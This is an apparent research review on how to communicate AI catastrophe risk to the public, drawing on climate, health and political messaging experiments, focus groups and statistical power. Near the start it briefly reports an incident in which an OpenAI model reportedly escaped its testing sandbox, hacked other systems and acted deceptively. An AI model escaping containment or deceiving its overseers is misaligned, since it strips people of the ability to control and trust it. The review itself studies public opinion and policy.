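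Engagious expected that talking about present harms first would earn enough credibility to then warn of catastrophe, but in the first round it did not. The script supported its warnings by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, full details emerged about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", an isolated environment for testing, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

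The firm now recommends a message in this order:

1. **Current problems**, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. **Emerging problems**, with the Hugging Face incident as the example.
3. **Future problems**, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or seize control, and AI itself becoming a threat.
4. **Government measures**, such as federal testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch".

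These were focus groups, and Engagious did not randomly assign participants to different messages. The script also changed in other ways between rounds. The claim that AI is dehumanising replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, and the new script included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes, or differences between the participants in the two rounds, could explain some of the improvement. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, so the responses of ten horrified participants are not independent evidence.

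Even so, the first round suggests that concern about jobs does not spread to catastrophe unaided. Conservatives heard about current problems and still found catastrophe implausible. An incident that resembled the catastrophe, in which an AI system got out of human control, seems to have changed their minds. This fits the argument about small-scale failures better than the idea that concern about any AI harm carries over. The incident also gives AI campaigners a real event to point to, which they have mostly lacked, although it was far smaller than a hurricane.

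Engagious also reports that participants in the first round supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This makes carry-over less important, because a campaigner who wants those policies may not need to change what people believe about extinction.

### The missing experiment

Randomly assigning people to the parts of Engagious' sequence would show which of them matter. The experiment would need a control group that reads about something unrelated, and four others:

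- one that reads only about a present harm, such as an AI agent deceiving the people who use it;
- one that reads only about a catastrophe, such as losing control of a more capable system;
- one that reads about both, with an explanation of how the first could lead to the second;
- one that reads about both, with no explanation.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Present harm alone and control | Whether concern carries over without any mention of catastrophe |
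| Both without an explanation and catastrophe alone | Whether mentioning a present harm makes a warning of catastrophe more effective |
| Both with and without an explanation | Whether people need someone to make the connection for them |

The texts should be equally long, so that people who read about two harms don't also have more to read. Researchers should repeat the test with different present harms, because deception by an AI agent resembles a loss of control much more closely than unemployment does. They should ask participants how likely a catastrophe seems and how worried they are, and have them divide a budget between the two problems to reveal any competition between them. Asking whether the message felt manipulative would test the objection about trust. Repeating the questions some weeks later would show whether the effects last.

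Questions about policy should include both narrow and broad remedies. If a message about a present harm increased support for age limits but not for independent testing of powerful models, campaigners would have reason to fear that it leads people away from measures against catastrophe.

The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or roughly 8,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between any two groups. That total is larger than the sample in any one of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, but smaller than the three samples combined.

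## Why does making a risk feel closer often leave policy views unchanged?

People who feel closer to climate change tend to do more about it, but messages designed to make people feel closer have very little effect. In *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of −0.24 between felt distance and climate action across 40 correlational studies with 36,305 participants. In 34 experiments with 57,855 participants, attempts to reduce distance had an average effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.03, or about 0.06 SD.

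The small effect in the experiments could mean that closeness hardly influences what people do, or that the messages hardly changed how close the risk felt. Suppose the whole correlation between closeness and climate action is causal, so that moving someone one SD closer raises their climate action by 0.24 SD. A message that moved people a quarter of an SD closer would then raise action by 0.06 SD, which is what the experiments found. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look at each step between the message and the policy view.

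### Many near messages don't make the risk feel near

In Keller's review of climate experiments, 10 of the 23 attempts to change how distant climate change felt failed at least partly. More recently, in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026) tried to bring climate change closer socially and in time, also with inconsistent effects on how distant it felt. So a campaigner can't assume that mentioning the reader's family or an earlier date will make the danger feel closer.

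It may help to have people relate the risk to their own experience. In *"Going the distance"?* (2024), Langlais and colleagues gave 349 French students a text about either the immediate or the distant consequences of climate change, then asked some of them to relate those consequences to their own direct experience. Reading about the immediate consequences made climate change feel closer only to students who had done this. Those students also saw more risk, reacted more emotionally and became more engaged in cutting emissions.

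If the four groups were equal, each had about 87 students, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 0.4 SD or more. Reading alone may have had a smaller effect that the researchers missed. The check on how close climate change felt may also be unreliable, because students who had just described how it affected their own lives could easily guess which answer the researchers expected.

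Even so, the result is consistent with the wider evidence. The distance exercise in the 63-country trial also had people write about their own lives. In their meta-analysis, Langlais and colleagues found larger effects when experimenters changed several dimensions of distance at once. Their exploratory analyses suggest that under the best conditions the effect on personal intentions could exceed a correlation of 0.10, or about 0.2 SD.

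### Some people already feel close

A message can't make a danger feel closer to someone who already feels it is here, and the 27 polls that UNSW describes suggest that most people see climate change that way. This lowers the message's average effect. If a message has no effect on 60% of an audience and shifts the rest by 0.25 SD, the average shift is only 0.1 SD.

Researchers sometimes blame a ceiling effect too quickly, though. Zhang and colleagues suggest it as a reason why a story about a Texas hurricane did not make climate change feel closer to Texans. But their participants' average distance score was about 2.5 on a scale from 1 (closest) to 5, so many of them could still have come to see climate change as closer. Perhaps one more paragraph about a storm would never have convinced those who still saw it as distant.

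### An exercise that did create closeness

Researchers need a reliable way to make a risk feel close before they can test how closeness affects policy views. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) seem to have found one in *The As-If Machine*. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life after a policy has failed. The system writes an opening based on a participant's answers to questions about their circumstances. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

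The researchers tried this on two topics. In the science funding experiment, participants imagined needing a specialist and learning that the first appointment was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the satellite security experiment, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day.

Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the same subject, about either a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment or the everyday effects of a satellite attack. The other used the same AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how many standard deviations (SD) higher the co-writers scored than each group.

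| | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but policy support, compared with the expert's story, rose more than three times as much for satellites as for science. So a similar gain in closeness can come with a large change in policy views or hardly any.

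Ashkinaze and colleagues think views on science funding didn't change because people had already made up their minds about it. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in views on science funding (3.9%) than on satellite security (0.7%), although both shares were small.

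The results for people who knew little about science funding are consistent with this. Just under half the participants rated their familiarity with it at 1 or 2 out of 7. In this group, co-writers felt 0.55 SD closer to the issue than readers of the expert's story and were 0.32 SD more supportive. Among the more familiar participants, co-writers felt 0.52 SD closer than people who had written about something unrelated, but their policy views were practically the same. In the satellite experiment, unfamiliar people also changed more, though the difference was clear only in the comparisons with unrelated writing.

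This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not control how settled people's views were. They also changed their questions between the experiments. The science measure had only two items, one on the share of federal spending that should go to medical research and one on how much the participant had personally benefited from American science, which is hardly a policy view. The satellite measure had seven items, including several on spending and on voting against politicians who cut that spending. Some of the difference between the experiments' results may come from the better questions in the satellite measure.

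Participants' comments suggest that closeness can also fail to change policy views because people don't connect the personal problem to the policy. About one in eight complaints about the science exercise came from people who had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a public issue. In the satellite experiment, one complaint in six was that the story described the disruption without explaining how the attack caused it or how a policy could prevent it. Someone writing about a missed appointment may think only about the appointment and never about a federal training grant.

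### How much policy support comes from closeness?

Ashkinaze and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain in policy support came through closeness. They used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into steps and multiplies them. Pooling the two experiments and comparing co-writers with people who read the expert's story, they estimated two steps:

- Co-writing made people feel 0.37 SD closer to the issue.
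- A person who felt one SD closer was 0.42 SD more supportive of the policy, after allowing for which group they were in and how immersed they were in the story.

The gain in support through closeness alone is therefore 0.37 × 0.42, or about 0.15 SD. People who felt closer were also more immersed, which added about 0.05 SD. Together, the two routes account for 59% of the total gain.

The same calculation applies to an ordinary text, which takes a minute to read and isn't about the reader's own life. If the text makes the risk feel 0.1 SD closer, policy support should rise by 0.1 × 0.42, or about 0.04 SD. A researcher would need nearly 9,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, so most climate experiments would miss it even if every step worked as the campaigner hoped.

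But the 0.42 is much less trustworthy than the 0.37 because it is only a correlation. People who already worried about satellites would probably report both more closeness and more support.

The science experiment gives a reason to doubt that closeness affects policy support as much as the correlation implies. According to the mediation analysis, co-writing should have raised support for science funding by 0.33 SD through closeness, compared with unrelated writing, but support rose by only 0.10 SD. Either something else about the exercise lowered support by about 0.23 SD, or closeness has a smaller effect than the correlation implies. The first is possible, since some participants thought a 14-month wait was unrealistic and may have become suspicious of the whole argument. If instead the true figure for closeness is 0.21 rather than 0.42, the ordinary text would raise policy support by only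 0.02 SD.

Other surveys suggest that the link between closeness and support for action is unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that Australians who felt closer to climate change were more willing to make personal sacrifices for the environment in one survey but not in a second.

### Closeness matters more to some people than to others

People's values may affect how much closeness changes their views. In the hurricane experiment, Zhang and colleagues also asked the Texans how important various goals were as guiding principles in life. Some goals concerned other people and nature. Others, which psychologists call self-enhancement values, concerned the person's own success, power and comfort.

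Texans who felt closer to climate change supported climate policy more, but this link was weaker among people with strong self-enhancement values. The researchers' equation implies that, for someone who scores 4 out of 5 on concern for others and 1 on self-enhancement, feeling one point closer to climate change goes with about 0.66 points more policy support. For someone with the same concern for others who scores 4 on self-enhancement, it goes with only about 0.28 points more.

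This is the opposite of what a campaigner might expect, since a message about harm to the reader's own home seems likely to appeal to people who put themselves first. One possible reason is that self-interest motivates people more to protect their own homes than to support a law.

There is also some experimental evidence, but it is inconsistent. In Schoenefeld and McCauley's Vermont experiment, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, people with strong self-enhancement values were *less* willing to act after reading about a local flood than after reading about one in Pakistan or reading nothing. This pattern did not appear in the Texas experiment, which compared local and distant storms. The Texas finding about felt closeness needs repeating because it came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after their texts had failed to change felt closeness.

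### Fear without a remedy

A person can feel close to a danger, care about it and still see no point in the proposed remedy. The best-known account of this is the extended parallel process model, a theory of frightening messages that comes from research on health campaigns. According to the model, people judge such a message in stages:

1. **They judge the threat.** They ask how severe it is and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems small, they ignore the message, as *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences* explains.
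2. **They judge the response.** If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and consider what they could do. They ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. **They deal with the danger or with their fear.** People who answer yes to both questions tend to take the action. People who don't may try to feel less afraid instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or rejecting the message. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* calls these two outcomes danger control and fear control.

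*Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging* applies the model to PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals that can contaminate drinking water. Someone may know that PFAS are harmful but not worry because she thinks her own water is clean. A message about her town's water would correct that, but it would change only her answer at the model's first stage. If nobody tells her about a filter or a clean-up plan, the model predicts that she may prefer not to think about the contamination.

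The evidence for the model comes mostly from health and safety, where people can protect themselves. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites a meta-analysis in which health messages based on the model had positive effects on behaviour. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* also reports results consistent with the model. A driver frightened of a crash can put the phone away and knows that this will work.

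For large public problems, the evidence is mixed. In the climate tournament run by Sinclair and colleagues, 13 of the 17 exercises made people think that environmental actions had more impact, but only six made them intend to do more. Confidence in one's own ability looks more useful. The two exercises that raised it most, writing to a child and listing the personal benefits of green habits, both increased intentions. Imagining a bad future frightened people and still raised their intentions, but the model could explain this too, because they could see how to prevent that future.

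Zhang and colleagues looked for avoidance more directly in their second experiment. They asked some participants to write about a time when climate change had made them anxious. Others read and summarised a passage about a recent Texas wildfire, and a control group wrote about their evening routine. The wildfire passage raised anxiety more than the control task, and writing about their own anxiety raised it further. The more anxious people were, the more they supported climate policy and the more tedious work they did for an environmental group. If fear usually led to avoidance, the most anxious people should have done less. But people who care about the climate are also more likely to be anxious about it, which could hide some avoidance.

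The kind of fear may matter. In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, people who felt more fearful supported climate policy more, while people who felt more dread supported it less. Dread may be closer to what the model describes, a feeling that something terrible is coming and nothing will stop it. The link between these emotions and policy support is again a correlation, and none of the ten emotions in the study clearly predicted how much effort people put into a task that helped the environment.

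Messages about health are a useful test because illness is about as personal as a threat can be. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review, found five experiments that compared a message about climate and health with no message or an unrelated one. In four of them, the health message increased support for climate policy or government action. This is the best evidence in this section that a personal threat can change policy views, though any new fact in the messages might have had the same effect. *Combating climate-induced health threats through Co-Constitutive Risk (CCR) Messaging* reports a preregistered experiment on dengue fever in which a text about the reader's personal risk did not change any of four attitudes to climate policy. The text also didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, so perhaps they never felt threatened.

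The model has two weaknesses as an explanation of why policy views stay the same. First, it can fit almost any result, since a researcher can always say afterwards that efficacy was high when a message worked and low when it failed. Second, it is about what people do, and telling a survey that you support a law takes little effort. A frightened person who doubts that the law would pass or work can still say they support it. Low efficacy probably better explains why supporters of a policy don't write to their legislator than why other people don't become supporters.

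### Which of these failures are likely for AI?

Messages about AI catastrophe will probably often fail to make it feel closer. Langlais's students could connect climate change with their own experiences, but nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI. Even a forecast with a short timeline may not help, since many readers seem not to adopt it. The satellite experiment is more hopeful, because its participants came to feel close to a disaster that had not happened by working out how much of an ordinary day, including paying by card, depends on satellites. In a similar exercise, people could work out what in their own town depends on software.

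Such an exercise might still strike people as far-fetched, since an AI catastrophe is stranger than a satellite failure, and more than a third of the complaints about the satellite story were that it was implausible. One participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". But some disbelief may do little damage, because these complaints were more common in the satellite experiment than in the science one, and policy support still rose more in the satellite experiment.

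Messages have more room to make AI catastrophe feel closer than to do the same for climate change, at least in terms of likelihood, because most Americans don't think extinction from AI is likely. They have less room to raise support for policy, because 86% of Americans already want independent safety standards for AI companies. To detect an effect, researchers should ask about more divisive policies, or ask how much people would give up to get a policy.

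It is harder to judge how settled people's views on AI are. AI is constantly in the news, which makes it resemble science funding, but probably few people have thought about who should test a new model before its release or what should happen if it fails. If Ashkinaze and colleagues' explanation is right, closeness could change views on these technical questions more than views on climate policy. The chance to change views on these questions will shrink as people hear more about them.

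The most serious difficulty is the lack of a clear remedy. Participants in the satellite experiment needed no expertise to see that spending more on security might keep satellites working. It is much less obvious to an ordinary reader that independent tests or a licensing system would stop people losing control of AI. The campaigner's near draft doesn't mention any action people could take. Adding a sentence about a specific law would give frightened readers something to support, provided they believe the law would work.

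## Do political identity and dislike of the remedy make near messages backfire?

A message that names a law gives frightened readers something to support, but some of them will dislike the law. Readers who distrust government may reject the law and then doubt the warning that came with it. Others may reject both because the politician behind them belongs to a party they oppose. In either case the message could backfire, moving readers in the opposite direction from the one intended.

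Backfire seems to be rare, and the climate experiment that people cite most often as evidence for it found it when the victims were far away. Little evidence suggests that nearness itself causes backfire. The choice of remedy may matter more, but the experiments on that are small, and AI has not yet divided voters the way climate change has.

### Rejecting the messenger or rejecting the remedy

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for judging evidence in a way that keeps one's views in line with one's group. He argues that one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that an opinion their group rejects can lose that person friends and standing. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) quote a Republican congressman who admitted that in the 1990s he dismissed climate change, without looking into the science, because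 Al Gore championed the issue.

Solution aversion means doubting a problem because one dislikes the remedy attached to it. A person doesn't have to belong to a group to do this. Someone with no party who hates taxes might doubt climate change because he expects it to lead to a carbon tax. Troy Campbell, who proposed the idea with Aaron Kay, told VICE News that people may deny climate science more because they fear the solution than because they fear the problem.

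Suppose the campaigner adds to the near draft that a senator wants AI companies to stop training larger models for a year. If readers are protecting their political identity, changing only the senator's party should change how dangerous they think AI is. If they dislike the remedy, changing only the proposal should have this effect.

Political identity and dislike of the remedy are hard to separate outside an experiment. Hart and Nisbet (2011), in *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, cite surveys in which better-educated Democrats saw climate change as more of a threat and better-educated Republicans saw it as less of one. This fits identity-protective cognition, since educated people probably know better what their side is supposed to think. But it could also reflect dislike of the remedy, since educated Republicans may know more about the proposed taxes and regulations.

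### Does the remedy change whether people believe in the problem?

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes Campbell and Kay's main experiment. Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. Some were given a carbon tax or other regulation, while others were given a policy that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology.

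When the remedy was regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the text said, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The remedy did not change Democrats' answers. Campbell argues that neither remedy threatened Democrats because most of them accept some free-market ideas.

Liberals reacted similarly when they disliked the remedy. In another experiment, people who favoured strict gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. This counts against what *The nature and origins of political polarization over science* calls the intrinsic thesis, that conservatives reject science because they have more dogmatic personalities.

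The gap of 33 percentage points is uncertain because the samples were small. Campbell and Kay's experiments had between 120 and 188 participants. If half of those in the climate experiment were Republicans, each percentage comes from fewer than 50 people, and the true gap might be only 10 or 15 points. Every participant also read about a remedy, so the result doesn't show whether reading about regulation lowered belief or reading about the free market raised it.

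In September 2020, other researchers tested solution aversion on 438 Americans, using COVID-19 as the threat. Participants watched a one-minute video that favoured either government regulation or market competition. They then estimated how many Americans would die by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines, and how many if they didn't. Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video only when assuming that people followed the guidelines, while strong supporters of free markets did so only when assuming that people didn't. The predicted pattern therefore appeared in two of four tests, which is modest support for solution aversion.

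None of these experiments varied how near the danger was, and solution aversion could affect the campaigner's distant draft as easily as the near one. But a near date might make the aversion worse, because a danger three years away calls for a law now. In Rogers and Bazerman's experiments, people accepted a costly law more readily if it started later, so a reader who dislikes regulation may find the near draft more threatening.

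### The backfire that came from distant victims

Hart and Nisbet's experiment with 240 adults is the usual evidence that climate messages backfire. Hazlitt's *Studies Show* describes the story that some participants read, in which rising temperatures could spread West Nile virus among people who work outdoors, especially farmers. Everyone who read the story saw the same eight photographs of farmers, but was told that the farmers lived in upstate New York, as the participants did, or in Georgia or France. A control group read no story.

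Democrats tended to identify with the farmers wherever the farmers lived. Republicans and independents identified little with farmers in Georgia or France, according to Big Think. Republicans who read about these distant farmers supported climate policy less than Republicans who read nothing. Hart and Nisbet did not find clearly lower support among Republicans who read about farmers in New York.

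The study therefore counts against distant messages. Sightline Institute's *Climate Change in My Back Yard* (2011) cited it to support its advice to make climate messages local, but cautioned that American conservatives may simply dislike France. The study also included Georgia, which partly addresses that concern.

The result is weak evidence in either direction. Hart and Nisbet divided 240 people by party and by story, which must have left few Republicans in each group. They also could not randomly assign how much people identified with the farmers, so it is unclear whether identification explains the drop. And they counted Georgia as distant although it is in the same country, whereas in Heinz's flood experiment a town elsewhere in Germany counted as near.

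A larger study suggests that near messages can reduce political division. Chu and Yang (2018), in *Taking climate change here and now*, gave 1,086 American adults a message that illustrated the effects of climate change with either a nearby, familiar example or a distant, unfamiliar one. Liberals and conservatives differed less in how they perceived climate change after reading about the nearby example. Similarly, in Brügger's first experiment, scepticism had no clear connection with perceived risk among students who read the near text.

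But a gap can narrow because conservatives become more concerned or because liberals become less concerned, and a campaigner would welcome only the first. The narrowing also did not extend to policy support or actions, which were just as closely linked to people's cultural worldview and environmental values whichever example they read.

Who is harmed may matter more to Republicans than where or when the harm occurs. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences* reports an experiment in which 700 Republicans judged descriptions of natural disasters that varied in several ways at once. Their attitudes were 2 to 5 percentage points more favourable to climate action when the disaster affected a group they belonged to. Making the disaster closer in place or time, or more likely, generally had no significant effect. Campaigners who want to raise conservatives' concern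 about AI might therefore do better to describe harm to people conservatives see as their own than to describe the harm as sooner.

### How often do people move the wrong way?

The idea of backfire became popular after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting a false political belief sometimes strengthened it. Later researchers have mostly failed to find this effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections with more than 10,000 people on 52 issues, chosen because they were divisive and backfire seemed most likely, and found that none backfired. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three experiments that gave people evidence or arguments against their existing views on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no backlash in any of them.

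These studies tested facts and arguments, which may provoke less resistance than a frightening story about the reader's family. The evidence on climate messages is similar, however:

- In the 76 American experiments that reviewers pooled, political affiliation made no significant difference to the effect of the messages.
- In the 63-country trial, the distance exercise raised belief even among people who had started out doubtful.
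- In an experiment with American climate sceptics, reading real news articles on the subject made them more concerned. Sceptics had predicted that such articles would harden their views.
- Sinclair's team has since repeated some of its exercises with nationally representative samples that included climate deniers. Sinclair (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, says that they worked again without backfire.

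Messages occasionally backfire, and not always among conservatives. Two large studies tested comparisons of today's environment with the past or the future. In the second study, but not the first, the comparison with the past made liberals less certain about climate change. When studies include many groups and outcomes, a few results will point the wrong way by chance, so a single case needs to be replicated before anyone bases a strategy on it.

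A rise in polarisation also doesn't prove that people are protecting their identity. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the evidence is equally consistent with people trying to reach accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which sources to trust.

Suppose three readers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. They then hear the head of an AI company warn of one.

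| What the reader thinks of the warning | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance of hearing it if it isn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives know the technology | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Executives always exaggerate | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Executives would stay quiet about a real danger | 40% | 60% | 7% |

The three readers started with the same estimate, heard the same warning and followed the ordinary rules of probability, but they now disagree, and one has lowered their estimate. If conservatives trust AI executives less than liberals do, the warning will divide the two groups even if nobody cares what their party thinks.

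Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups doubted AI executives' warnings but responded better to an account of a real incident. They may have been doubting the source rather than protecting a political identity. That is encouraging, because better evidence can still persuade someone who doubts the source, while someone protecting an identity has a reason to resist it. A warning from someone they trust should help in both cases.

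### Does talk of extinction trigger defences against death?

Another possible source of backfire, unrelated to politics, is the fear of death. Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, holds that people control this fear by clinging to their self-esteem and to a worldview that gives life meaning. A reminder of death should make them defend both more strongly.

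Trippenbach and colleagues use the theory to argue that warnings of extinction catch people's attention and then make them dismiss the message. They suspect that people already working on AI safety are unusual because they can think about such warnings and still act. If they are right, the near draft should do worse than the distant one, since a reader told she may die within three years has more reason to think about her own death than one told about the end of the century.

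But a large replication failed to support the theory. In the original 1994 experiment, American students wrote about either their own death or a neutral subject, then read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. Students who had written about death preferred the writer who praised the country by a wider margin. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 4* (2022), with 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others designed their own version. The effect did not appear in either group of laboratories.

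Supporters of the theory had objected that an early version of the analysis departed from the team's plan, but the published version still found no effect. However, it tested only one kind of defence, so people who don't become more patriotic after thinking about death might still avoid an article about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are more relevant to AI. People who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, which suggests that such headlines don't usually trigger denial. But participants didn't choose what to read, so the experiments can't show how many people would have avoided the headlines. Messages about extinction came last in Trippenbach's own test, but that may be because people thought extinction was unlikely.

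Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed a similar defensive reaction to messages about climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, they argued from two experiments that dire messages threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people respond by doubting global warming. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) describe the finding in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, writing that people with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical if the problem seemed unsolvable and less sceptical if it seemed solvable. Psychologists still disagree about whether dire messages have these effects.

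### Has AI become a partisan issue?

Political identity can distort people's judgement of AI only if they think their side has a position on it. In late 2024, parties mostly didn't have one. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation barely featured in party platforms or parties' social media in Europe and the US. Voters also knew little about the subject. In the three-country study by Battiston and colleagues, only 24% of the control group could pick the correct description of how large language models work from three answers.

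The politician's statements in that experiment had almost the opposite of a backfire effect. The pessimistic statement had more influence on people who had been hopeful about AI and automation, and the optimistic one had more influence on people who had been worried, so reading about the subject brought people closer together. This is partly to be expected, since someone who is already very worried can't become much more so. Battiston and colleagues made the politician fictional to keep participants from mistaking the statement for a real leader's speech. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a real party leader takes a side.

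More recent surveys also suggest broad agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that left-right ideology did not predict support for regulating AI. That result combines all seven countries, so the US could still be divided. But in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% of Americans wanted independent safety standards. If Republicans and Democrats each make up 30% of adults, more than half of each party must have wanted them.

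Agreement of this kind can disappear quickly. Hart and Nisbet cite polls in which the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether people are the main cause of global warming grew from 16 percentage points in 2003 to 29 in 2008. They say that voters take such positions mainly from party leaders. The Trump administration has favoured rapid AI development, as Trippenbach and colleagues note, so Republicans may come to see warnings about AI as an attack on their side. However, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper, suggests that conservatives were not naturally enthusiastic about the technology. All these measurements predate the November 2026 midterm elections.

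We don't yet know whether solution aversion applies to AI. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the remedy, asking people to choose between proposals that put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, while the other two features made only about a quarter as much difference. But the researchers measured how much people liked each remedy. Detecting solution aversion would require measuring whether the remedy changed how dangerous people thought AI was. Battiston's experiment doesn't resolve this either, because each statement changed both the description of the problem and the promised policy.

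In a direct test, everyone would read the same description of people losing control of AI, followed by a randomly assigned remedy (a year-long pause in development, compulsory independent audits, an international treaty or voluntary company standards) or no remedy. They would then rate how likely the catastrophe seemed. If conservatives rated it less likely after reading about a pause than after reading about company standards, that would be solution aversion. Comparing both groups with the no-remedy group would show whether the pause had lowered their estimates or the standards had raised them, which Campbell and Kay's design could not show. Giving half of each group a near date and half a distant one would show whether a disliked remedy lowers estimates more when the danger is close.

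## How large are the effects of a single message, and how long do they last?

Backfire may be rare partly because a single message seldom changes attitudes much in either direction. A short text about a familiar risk usually shifts attitudes by around 0.1 standard deviations, and much of that shift can fade within weeks. Most experiments on messages that frame a risk as near, including the one on AI timelines, are too small to detect such effects reliably. They also provide little evidence about the effect of months of similar messages.

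### Why one text changes so little

In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested whether giving people a different reason for climate policy would raise support for it. In two experiments with 1,664 Americans, some participants read that climate policy would reduce the risks of climate change. Others read that it would help the economy, build stronger communities or protect people's health, which campaigners had hoped would feel more personal. None of these reasons consistently raised support, either overall or among sceptics.

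Bernauer and McGrath suggest that participants arrive "pre-treated", having already heard many claims about the costs and benefits of climate policy, including some that contradict the experiment's text. The control group has heard these claims too, so an experiment measures only what one more message adds. That may be very little even if earlier messages had a large effect.

However, their experiments could easily have missed a small effect. Even a single experiment with all 1,664 people split into four equal groups would have missed a true difference of 0.1 SD about 70% of the time.

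Research on other political subjects is more encouraging. In 2022 Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner pooled more than a hundred experiments on political framing, which means emphasising one aspect of an issue over others. Framing had a medium-sized effect on attitudes but a negligible effect on behaviour. The effect on attitudes largely disappeared when people read competing frames, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

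A single news article about climate change has a smaller effect. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which 935 climate sceptics each read one of 60 climate articles or an unrelated one. The climate articles raised belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.23 SD, but an index that also covered policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.07 SD. If the index is a simple average of the four measures, the other three rose by an average of about 0.02 SD.

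### How many people an experiment needs

Small effects are hard to detect because people's answers vary widely. When a researcher compares two groups of *n* people each, chance alone makes the difference between their averages vary by about √(2/*n*) SD, which is called the standard error. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the true effect were exactly that large, the experiment would miss it half the time, because half of all estimates fall below the truth. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of success, known as 80% power. For that, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives:

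*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

| True effect (SD) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, which matters most when researchers compare a near text with a distant one.

### What the AI timeline experiment could have found

If its groups were equal, with about 610 people each, Menon and Zhang's study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 SD between groups given different forecast dates. It had roughly a 42% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 SD, and a 14% chance if the true difference was 0.05 SD.

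They had a better chance of finding an effect of reading any forecast, because they compared the control group with all three forecast groups together, about 1,830 people. That comparison could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.13 SD. The extra participants may partly explain why they found that forecasts raised concern but not that the date mattered.

If the 2026 and 2060 groups had the same average worry, the 95% interval for the true difference would run from about −0.11 to 0.11 SD. So the null result is good evidence that bringing the date forward in a text like this one doesn't raise worry by 0.2 or 0.3 SD, but it doesn't rule out an effect of 0.05 SD. In their abstract, published by UC Merced, Menon and Zhang connect their results to a larger literature showing that making people feel closer to a risk doesn't necessarily increase policy support. They describe that literature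 fairly, but many of its studies were also too small to detect a modest effect.

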